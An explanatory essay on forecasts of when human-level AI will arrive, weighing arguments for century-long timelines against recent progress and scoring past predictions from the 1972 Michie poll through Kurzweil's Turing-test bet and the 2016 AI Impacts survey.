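In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He saw nothing to distinguish the current AI boom from earlier ones. He also distrusted researchers' estimates of fifty years because their answers changed with the wording of the question, a pattern that later surveys confirmed. He argued that if progress comes in small steps and nobody knows how many remain, there is good reason to think human-level AI is not, say, five years away.

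More recently he has written and talked about AI without revising that date. In his mid-2026 post *This time is always different*, he argues that AIs are humanity's descendants, not its rivals, but doesn't say when they will match people. His book *The Age of Em* describes a society of computer-emulated human brains. About ten years after it came out, he said in an Info-Tech Research Group interview, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that he had come to fear, "and maybe even expect", that this future would arrive later than he had hoped.

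### Missing discoveries

Many technologists doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce human-level AI. LeCun calls large language models a dead end, and Brooks said in 2018 that he expected human-level AI to take until 2200. Many academics share the doubt. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling would lead to AGI.

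| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| AI lacks abilities that human-level work requires, such as learning on the job | Some failures that critics once cited have since disappeared |
| Scaling up current methods won't supply them | "Current methods" keep changing, and recent additions have worked |
| The missing discoveries will take many decades | People who accept both other premises often give dates within ten years |

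The AAAI respondents answered only the question about scaling, so their answers don't indicate how long another approach will take. Some people who think current systems fall short still think AGI could come within years. In April 2026 Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide, but he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Marcus thinks today's systems aren't close to AGI, but he accepts a range that begins in 2031. In the Cybernews poll, at least 17% of researchers must have thought both that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years.

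Anyone who predicts that AI will take a century because it needs new ideas has to say how many ideas are missing and how often researchers find them. If AI needs three more discoveries and researchers make one every seven years on average, the average wait is 21 years. An average wait of a century would require about fourteen discoveries at that rate, or three that come about 33 years apart.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers known for defending late dates, ask in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* how many core abilities AI needs before it can transform the economy, and how many it has gained in the last 10 or 15 years. Erdil contrasts this with extrapolating from the tiny share of the economy that AI has automated so far. He says that Hanson likes that sort of calculation and that it gives an answer of centuries, but that he and Besiroglu disagree with it.

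Since 2017, important ideas seem to have come more often than once every 33 years. Ord, writing for Forethought, points out that nine years ago there were no large language models and no transformers, the type of neural network they run on. Reasoning models are even newer. In March 2025, Todd identified four sources of progress: bigger initial training runs, training by trial and reward, more computation while answering, and better software for letting models act. All four were still working in October 2026. Respondents who told AAAI that "current approaches" would fall short may have been right about the approaches of early 2025 but wrong that AGI was distant.

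The results of 2026 have answered some specific objections, such as the doubt that language models could do long stretches of programming, but not others. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts, he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". By summer 2026, models were completing software tasks that take a professional a full day.

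AI has been slower to automate work that is less tidy than programming. According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects in April. The article also mentions evidence from METR that AI can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, so such a high failure rate doesn't show that success is far off.

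Hassabis's complaints from January 2026 also mostly still hold. He said that solving an open mathematical problem was much less impressive than thinking of a deep new conjecture. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be astonishing, but it would settle a conjecture that Riemann made in 1859. Robots also remain a weak point. Before the year began, Marcus predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", and he cited Brooks on how hard it is to make them work in real homes. That weakness matters a great deal for replacing every worker, though it matters little for the AI Futures Project's milestones.

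### Slow diffusion

A machine that can do a job doesn't replace anyone until an employer adopts it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing a method, building a useful product, and changing how people and organisations work as separate steps. The large gains from switching factories from steam to electricity came decades after the switch, once owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around the new motors.

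| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Products that work reliably lag well behind impressive models | More capable models may need less adapting to each workplace |
| Organisations, laws and habits change slowly | AI has spread faster than electricity did, at least in programming |
| Full automation has to cover every physical, rare and legally restricted task | Most labour could be automated long before the last task is |

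Their example from medicine shows why products lag. A software company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the illness.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, well short of a century. The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, places them in a chart among "the patient", together with the economist Daron Acemoglu. The label covers people who think AI will take more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably, because it is brittle, learns poorly from context, handles unusual cases badly and faces friction inside organisations. The group could therefore include someone who expects AGI in 2040.

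Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic about how much AI will raise productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade. He was talking only about the next ten years, but if displacement continued at ten percentage points a decade, it would take a century to reach every job. That calculation extrapolates from one decade, as Hanson's did from two.

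Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates separately in *My AI Opinions* (2026) when AGI will arrive and how long it will take to spread. He thinks AGI is 50% likely by 2034, and that the "diffusion gap" after it is 50% likely to last less than ten years. He also thinks it 50% likely that AI will take less than four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge jobs to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. So in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI exists before employers have finished adopting human-level AI. On that view, diffusion is slow, but that doesn't mean very capable machines are far off.

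Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a small example of the same separation. The author tried several of his own tasks on AI, including moving a finished article onto two websites. The AI did part of this but handled the footnotes badly. He gave it a 50% chance of doing the whole task by mid-2028, but said he didn't therefore expect to lose his job by early 2029.

Slow adoption shouldn't affect the survey date of 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL), because the question was about feasibility. Legal barriers shouldn't matter much either, since respondents were told to ignore advantages that come only from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. Respondents who followed these instructions needed some other reason for a late date.

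A better reason for a late date is that every occupation has to be automatable. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, and each has a 99.9% chance of being automatable by some year, independently of the rest. The chance that all 1,000 are automatable by then is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real occupations aren't independent, since a robot that can do most manual jobs can probably do another one too, so this calculation overstates the difficulty. But it shows how someone could expect machines to do nearly all work by 2060 and still give a much later date for all of it.

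Even the jobs that seem safest may not employ many people. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* (TAI is transformative AI) includes "intent communicators", who find out what customers want and turn it into instructions for technical systems. It estimates that running a given system might still take 40–80% fewer people. The remaining jobs may also disappear once customers are comfortable talking to the AI directly.

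### Slowing inputs

The best argument for keeping a long wait in mind is that computing power may become too expensive to keep growing at its recent pace. Besiroglu estimates that the computing power used in AI has grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the past ten years. If cheaper chips could supply half of the next nine, higher spending would have to supply the other four and a half. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States.

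| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Rapid growth in computing power has driven much of AI's progress | Better algorithms have also contributed, and can continue without it |
| That growth has to slow around 2030 | AI companies' revenue may pay for several more years of it |
| Nothing else will speed up enough to compensate | AI may take over AI research before the slowdown arrives |

A made-up example shows how slower growth in computing power affects an AGI timeline. At the start of 2027, a forecaster thinks that each tenfold increase in computing power has a 25% chance of producing AGI if it hasn't arrived already. Computing power grows tenfold every two years until the start of 2031 and every ten years after that. When growth slows, her yearly chance of AGI, if it still hasn't arrived, falls from about 13% to about 3%.

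| | Fast growth continues | Growth slows in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Late 2031 | Early 2035 |
| 90th percentile | 2043 | 2091 |

The slowdown moves her median by a little over three years and her 90th percentile by 48. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, her median becomes 2055, even though she has learned only that it didn't arrive in the fast years.

Forecasters with early medians also give some probability to much later dates. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Lifland's range was 2028 to 2165. Ord has a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Alexander expects a bottleneck in computing power around 2028 and also gives some probability to the years after 2045.

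How much weight the tail deserves depends mostly on the third premise. If automated researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, they could find better algorithms before computing power runs short. Money is also arriving faster than many expected. 80,000 Hours reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%. A few years of such growth would be enough to pay for much larger training runs, though it can't last because revenue would soon exceed the world's entire output.

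Hanson makes a similar argument about people instead of chips, over a longer timescale, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will shrink once falling birth rates shrink the population. He then calculates how much innovation is left before progress stops, perhaps for centuries.

A growing economy doubles every *D* years, and a shrinking one of the same initial size halves every *H* years. The shrinking economy produces only a finite total, even over an infinite future. The growing one produces that much in

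*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years.

With a doubling time of 23.9 years and a halving time of 60, *T* is about 43 years. Hanson adds 30 years of ordinary growth before the decline begins, for a total of 73 years' worth of innovation at the present pace. Other birth rates give totals between 58 and 92 years. He thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI with that much innovation, and if humanity fails, the wait could last for centuries.

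The calculation is sound, but it matters only to someone who already thinks AGI needs about seventy more years of ordinary progress. The dates from the survey (for machines that can do every task), the LEAP panel and every company leader fall well before the deadline. Economists also dispute how directly innovation depends on the number of people, because better institutions or tools could let fewer researchers achieve more.

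### Who still expects to wait a century

Very few prominent people have recently given a median date roughly a century away. Brooks did so in 2018 and Hanson in 2019. The clearest current example is a survey of AI researchers, which gave a pooled date of 2098 for every occupation and 2042 for every task.

The people now known for predicting late dates are much closer to other forecasters. Forethought uses Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as its example of long timelines, but his median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. His dates have moved earlier since 2023. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil argues the cautious side against his colleague Matthew Barnett, who warns that his own bullish case might not sound very bullish next to Amodei's predictions for 2026 and 2027.

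Before ChatGPT, a sceptic might have said that there was no sign of AGI arriving in the next thirty years and that it was too early to prepare. Erdil's date of 2045 was only about twenty years away when he gave it, which illustrates the change Toner described.

The burden of proof has shifted along with the dates. People used to dismiss predictions of human-level AI within a few decades as armchair speculation and ask for solid evidence, such as clear trends. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, shares some of that caution but is no longer sure that it favours distant dates. In 2012 Hanson could present a century as the conservative estimate because the record showed twenty years of steady, modest progress. A cautious extrapolation of the trends in software now gives a date within a few years. Plumbing and surgery have no comparable trend, so a late date for those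 jobs is still easy to defend.

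## Forecasts made in the 2000s, compared with what happened

Hanson's guess of "at least a century" was unremarkable in 2012. In 2005, a panel of technology experts expected machines to become equivalent to the human brain in 2085. In 2006, two-fifths of respondents to a poll at an AI anniversary conference said computers would never simulate all of human intelligence. But researchers who were trying to build AGI expected a machine to pass for a person by 2040, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had already predicted 2029. Forecasters have therefore disagreed for at least twenty years about whether human-level AI is decades or a century away, and enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts on each side.

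### Polls from 1972 to 2011

The oldest known poll, taken in 1972 and published by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie, has the same split. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI estimated when a computer would show adult human intelligence. Their answers divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, but Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that there seem to have been only five options, so people who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

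ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the year of the median forecast, but it was well short of an intelligent adult. Those who said 20 years were badly wrong. The error in the median depends on when human-level AI arrives, which nobody knows yet. If it arrives in 2032, the median will have missed by ten years, a respectable error for a forecast made 60 years earlier.

William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science) to estimate when 76 possible achievements would happen. His *Survey of NBIC Applications* gives 2085 as their median date for when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain, the latest date on the list. The panel expected surgical nanorobots, a complete map of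 the brain's connections and profitable use of resources from the Moon, Mars or asteroids in 2050.

Few of the 26 worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain their very late date for the brain, because their other forecasts erred in both directions. They thought that by 2025 the human body would be more durable and more resistant to ageing, which was much too hopeful. They also thought that by 2025 many people would carry an AI adviser that understood their emotions and helped them with decisions. People now use chatbots on their phones this way, whether or not the chatbots can be said to understand emotions. The panel expected affordable sequencing of any individual's genome in 2035, but laboratories were doing it for around $1,000 by the mid-2010s.

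The 2006 poll took place at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field. Respondents estimated when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said it would take more than 50 years, another 41% said it would never happen, and the remaining 18% expected it sooner. The wording resembles the conjecture in the original workshop's proposal that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). On a plain reading, the 41% who answered "never" were rejecting the field's founding conjecture.

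It is hard to know how much that matters, because the sources disagree about who the respondents were. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes them as a hand-picked group of academic AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who thinks many were probably college students and suggests that some took the question to be partly about consciousness. Nobody seems to know how many people answered, and the page with the original results is no longer online.

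Goertzel and colleagues polled 21 attendees at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people working towards AGI, about four milestones: passing a Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a human), solving problems like a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Seven of the 21 expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years, according to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland's post on the technology site Slashdot.

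Two other polls gave similar dates. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. The median of the 888 answers was between 2030 and 2050, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a median of 2050 among people questioned at a conference in Oxford. The same people gave IBM's Watson a 64.5% chance of winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* shortly before it did.

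| Year | Who answered | What machines must do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists in or near AI | Show adult human intelligence | Even split between 20, 50 and over 50 years |
| 2005 | 26 technology experts, few of them in AI | Be functionally equivalent to the brain | Median 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50 attendees, number unknown | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% over 50 years, 41% never |
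| 2007 | 888 people online | Surpass human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| 2009 | 21 AGI-09 attendees | Pass a Turing test | 50% by 2040 |
| 2011 | Attendees of an Oxford conference | Reach human-level intelligence | 50% by 2050 |

Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with Klein's and those from AI@50, since all three showed that significant numbers of informed people expected AGI around the middle of the century. That is a strange summary of the AI@50 poll, in which 82% answered "more than 50 years" or "never". The dates differed by group, as they did in later surveys. People who attended an AGI conference or answered a futurist's online poll gave dates a few decades away, while people from other fields or at a general AI conference gave much later dates. The questions differed too, and simulating *every* aspect of intelligence is a far stricter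 requirement than passing for human in conversation.

The AGI-09 attendees' views on how AGI would be developed are easier to judge now than their dates. Goertzel and colleagues asked them how much sooner each milestone would come if AGI research got $100 billion a year (a typo made this $1 billion on some forms). Most respondents moved their dates by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several thought so much money would slow the field by turning scholars into administrators. None of the specific technical approaches listed on the form, which included neural networks, had strong support from more than a few respondents.

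Nearly all the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, and companies improved them largely by spending more and more on computing power. So the most optimistic group of the 2000s misjudged both which method would work and how much money would help. If AGI would have arrived around 2040 without that spending, as they expected, it should now arrive sooner.

### Forecasts by named people

Most of the individual forecasts that people argued about in the 2000s were for earlier dates than any of these medians. Some had been made in the late 1980s and 1990s.

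| Forecaster | Where | Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | *Mind Children*, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities around 2010 | Date passed, failed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | His institute's writings, about 2001 | Superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Date passed, failed |
| Vernor Vinge | *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
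| Nick Bostrom | *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, 1998 | Superhuman AI in the first third of the century | Open |
| Shane Legg | His blog, 2011 | Human-level AI, with a mean date of 2028 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open, but partly testable |
| Ray Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |

Moravec, a roboticist, based his forecast on when computers would match the brain's processing speed, which he estimated as equivalent to about 10¹³ operations a second. Computers reached that speed ahead of schedule. By the end of 2010 the fastest supercomputer did more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, over a hundred times his figure, but had nothing like humanlike abilities. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, lists his forecast as falsified. By 1999 Moravec had already moved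 his own date to around 2040.

Yudkowsky's central guess was at least 16 years too early, which is awkward for the rationalist community that later grew up around him. He was in his early twenties and expected his own small institute to build the superhuman AI. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That disavowal covers both his dates and his old optimism about how such a machine would behave.

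Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The first claim can't be scored yet, because people arguably did have the means in 2023 if today's methods turn out to need only more computing power. The second claim's deadline is four years away.

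In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), Bostrom set out a case for superhuman AI by about 2033. Like Moravec, he started from estimates of the brain's processing power and of when hardware would match it, but he also discussed where the software would come from.

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, gave a full probability distribution. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, as a log-normal curve (one with a long tail of late dates) with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, provided nothing like a nuclear war happened. The median follows from the other two, because for any log-normal curve

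median = mean^(2/3) × mode^(1/3),

with both measured in years from the start of the curve. Counting from the end of 2011, the mean is about 16.5 years and the mode about 13.5, so the median is about 15.4 years, or the middle of 2027. The same curve gives a 47% chance by the end of 2026 and leaves 10% for dates after about 2036. So Legg's forecast won't simply fail if 2028 ends without human-level AI, although each further year would count against it.

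### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil has kept the same date for longer than anyone else here. He recalls that when he first gave it in 1999, Stanford held a conference of a thousand people to discuss it, and that they thought such a machine would come but would take 100 years (РИА Новости, *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества*, "Genius scientist predicted the exact date of the end of humanity", 2026). He kept both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book (Mediafax, *„Profetul” singularității*, "The 'prophet' of the singularity").

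Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean a transformation so deep that nobody can picture life after it, as people merge with machines of vastly greater intelligence. He chose the year because he calculated that, by the mid-2040s, the computing hardware being produced would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing in particular should happen at a billion, and that the changes he expects in the early 2030s would already be profoundly disruptive. If capacity doubles every year, as he tends to assume for computers, a threshold of a million would make the singularity ten years earlier, and a threshold of a trillion would make it ten years later.

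One version of the 2029 forecast has a clearer test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor does, according to Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002). Kapor argued that human conversation draws on having a body, emotions and a life to talk about, and that a computer without these would be recognizable as a machine.

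Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules. A committee of three, on which each man has a seat or a representative, chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer and the foils may invent whatever life stories they like. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

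- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- match or beat at least two of the three foils when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, going by each candidate's median rank.

These rules are stricter than they look. If a machine imitates people so well that each judge can only guess which of the four it is, each judge has a three-in-four chance of calling it human, and it convinces at least two of them 84% of the time. It must also rank in the top half, with ties counting in its favour. A perfect imitator's rank is pure luck, so it is guaranteed only at least a 50% chance of passing this part. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must win.

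The bet is still open. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). Their median date for AI passing a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029 at the time. That median is hard to reconcile with an 85% chance of a pass by December 2029 if the tests are equally hard, so forecasters presumably think the bet's version is easier or haven't compared the two.

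Claims that a machine has passed a Turing test don't settle the bet, which depends on its own committee and judges. In 2014 the developers of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman said it had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil disagreed and posted a transcript to show why, even though accepting the claim would have helped him. He also expected many more dubious claims before a real pass. In June 2026, Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* reported that two language models had convinced people they were human. Researchers may no longer care much about the test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes it as a benchmark that the field largely gave up years ago. But anyone on the bet's committee can call for a session by raising the money for it, and the rules provide for a final one in 2029.

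### Marking Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters on what the world would be like in 2009 and 2019, so readers can test Kurzweil's forecasts without waiting until 2029. He graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. RIA Novosti repeated that figure in March 2026 as his general accuracy, and it appears in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter whose author calls him "my mentor".

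Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the predictions in the same chapter. They judged only about two-fifths true or weakly true, and about as many false or weakly false. When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the share judged true or weakly true fell to roughly a quarter, and just over half of the verdicts were "false" rather than "weakly false".

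Most of the difference for 2009 probably comes from how each side read vague sentences. For example, a forecaster who predicted that people would "routinely" dictate their documents may remember meaning that the software would be good enough, and mark the prediction correct because the software was on sale, while a stranger who looks around an ordinary office will mark it false. Nearly every prediction about daily life can be read in both ways, and the forecaster will tend to choose the more favorable reading without being dishonest. The volunteers could also answer that they couldn't decide, which lowered the share of "true" verdicts.

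Neither score alone is much evidence about 2029, because a list can contain any number of easy predictions, such as that computers will get faster. The drop in score between the two chapters is more informative, since Armstrong used much the same method for both. Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate at twenty years than at ten, and his most common mistake was to expect products in everyday use long before people adopted them. That record suggests that his 2029 date, set thirty years ahead, is too early. But 2019 came just before language models began to improve quickly, so AI could still catch up with his forecast.

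### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median of a group's forecasts. If an author had only given a date for AI below or above human level, he used that date unchanged.

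Predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, often by 50 years, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting human-level AI, and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

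Researchers may favor forecasts of about 20 years because that is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough off that nobody will check during their careers. But median dates also move later as years pass without the milestone, even when forecasters don't change their minds. Someone who gives AI a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median 20 years away.

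Armstrong and Sotala also tested a suspicion known as the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of that date, about nine would have fallen that close by chance, so there is little sign of the effect. The test doesn't rule out a milder bias toward dates people expect to live to see.

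The finding about experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* found in 2016 that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how someone reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant relying on an expert's intuition without further argument. That label applied to 62 predictions. Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and two others ended up in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

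Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group is tiny, as Armstrong warned, but the correction reverses the original result. The groups do differ, and in the same order as in the polls. AGI researchers and futurists expect AI within a few decades, other AI researchers are divided, and half of the dates given by everyone else are most of a century away or later. These differences don't show that any of the groups is good at forecasting.

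Grace also corrects the common claim that AI researchers have promised human-level machines in twenty years ever since the field began. The collection contains only 11 predictions from before 1980 other than Michie's poll, and most are public statements, which tend to come from people with something exciting to announce. By comparison, 63 scientists answered Michie's question, and their median was 50 years.

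Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases in detail in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), starting with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. They found that experts were generally overconfident, and they thought explicit models were more reliable than judgement alone. Moravec's forecast is a reason for caution about relying on explicit models, because he had one and most of its inputs were fine.

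### The record by late 2026

Forecasts of superhuman or humanlike machines by 2010 failed completely. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) covers 23 people whose dates have passed, and all but one had predicted too much too soon. That doesn't show that people who predict early dates are less accurate than those who predict late ones, because such a list is nearly guaranteed to consist mostly of predictions that were too early. An early date fails once its year ends without the machine, but a forecast of "2085" or "never" could have failed by now only if the machine had already arrived.

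A fairer method is to ask how surprised each forecaster should be by what has happened since. Suppose that in 2006 one person gave a 5% chance, and another a 40% chance, that within twenty years computers would hold conversations that people mistake for human ones and solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. Both have happened, which favours the second person by eight to one, even though neither person's date for AGI has arrived. Few of those who said "never" at AI@50 can have thought such machines very likely by 2026. By this standard, the forecasts of "never" and 2085 have done badly, at least for desk work, and less badly for physical work, where robots still struggle.

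Even the AGI-09 attendees may have been too cautious about conversation. Their medians imply only about a 22% chance that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2026. Whether a machine has passed depends on the version of the test. When attendees asked, the organisers told them to think of an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, because a chatbot might pass the shorter test with tricks.

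The forecasts for 2028 and 2029 are still open, and they look far more plausible than they did in 2009. If one comes true, the forecaster will deserve some credit, but less than the press will give, because a few of 95 published dates spread over a century are bound to land near the right one. Kurzweil's consistency doesn't earn him much extra credit. He kept the same date for 27 years while the evidence about AI changed enormously, which suggests that he wasn't using most of it.

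The reasons behind a forecast are a better guide than its date to whether the forecaster understood what was coming. Kurzweil said human-level AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain. The systems that now make his date of 2029 seem possible came from training neural networks on enormous quantities of text, which required very little knowledge of how the brain works. His broader claim, that computing power would keep growing exponentially and that AI would benefit, has held up well. Legg took that claim from Kurzweil's book, added that data would grow in the same way, and concluded that methods able to use ever more of both would outperform the others. Of the reasons people gave at the time, his are the closest to what happened.

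Forecasters have also been right about a step and wrong about what would follow from it. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* describes how some of the first AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Kurzweil's bet may turn out the same way. РИА Новости describes the AGI he predicts as a computer able to do any job and any task better and faster than people, which is close to high-level machine intelligence. But a machine could win him the bet in 2029 by chatting convincingly with each judge for two hours at a time and still be unable to do physical jobs such as fitting a boiler.

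## How forecasts made since 2016 have scored

Kurzweil and Kapor may have to wait three more years for the result of their bet, and most people who have predicted a date for human-level AI since 2016 will have to wait longer. The forecasts that have already come due are mostly about smaller things, such as a test score, a company's revenue or a medal in a mathematics contest. These short-range forecasts are the only direct way to check the accuracy of the people whose long-range forecasts get quoted.

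The test is seriously limited because two people can agree about next year's scores but disagree by decades about when AI will match or replace human workers. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ crucially in how far they trust benchmarks as a sign of progress towards machines that can do every task. If both expect a model to score 80% by December and it does, the result doesn't show whose timeline is more accurate.

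The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between how accurate participants in the institute's 2022 tournament were on the questions settled so far and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

### AI researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Alexander checked their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). By his count, six milestones had arrived before the median forecast and six were late. Researchers had expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2019 and to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and both dates were exactly right. Simple Python programming came five years early. Folding laundry, expected around 2021, and beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*, expected in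 2020, were both late.

The researchers' median forecasts dated eleven of the 32 milestones to 2023 or earlier. Eleven had happened by then, but only five of those were among the eleven forecast. Alexander's tables disagree about whether two of the others, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, had happened, so the total may be nine. The researchers predicted the overall pace well but were often wrong about which tasks AI would manage first.

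When AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, the forecast dates were far too late. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, all before the new median dates. Researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Three had already happened before the survey. For example, AI beat poker champions in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey, reached another five, which researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

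Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved about three years later, halfway between respondents keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. Someone who always answers "six years" for a moderately hard task would be right in 2016 but wrong in 2022 if AI managed the task in 2022. The 2016 survey's good result may therefore be partly luck.

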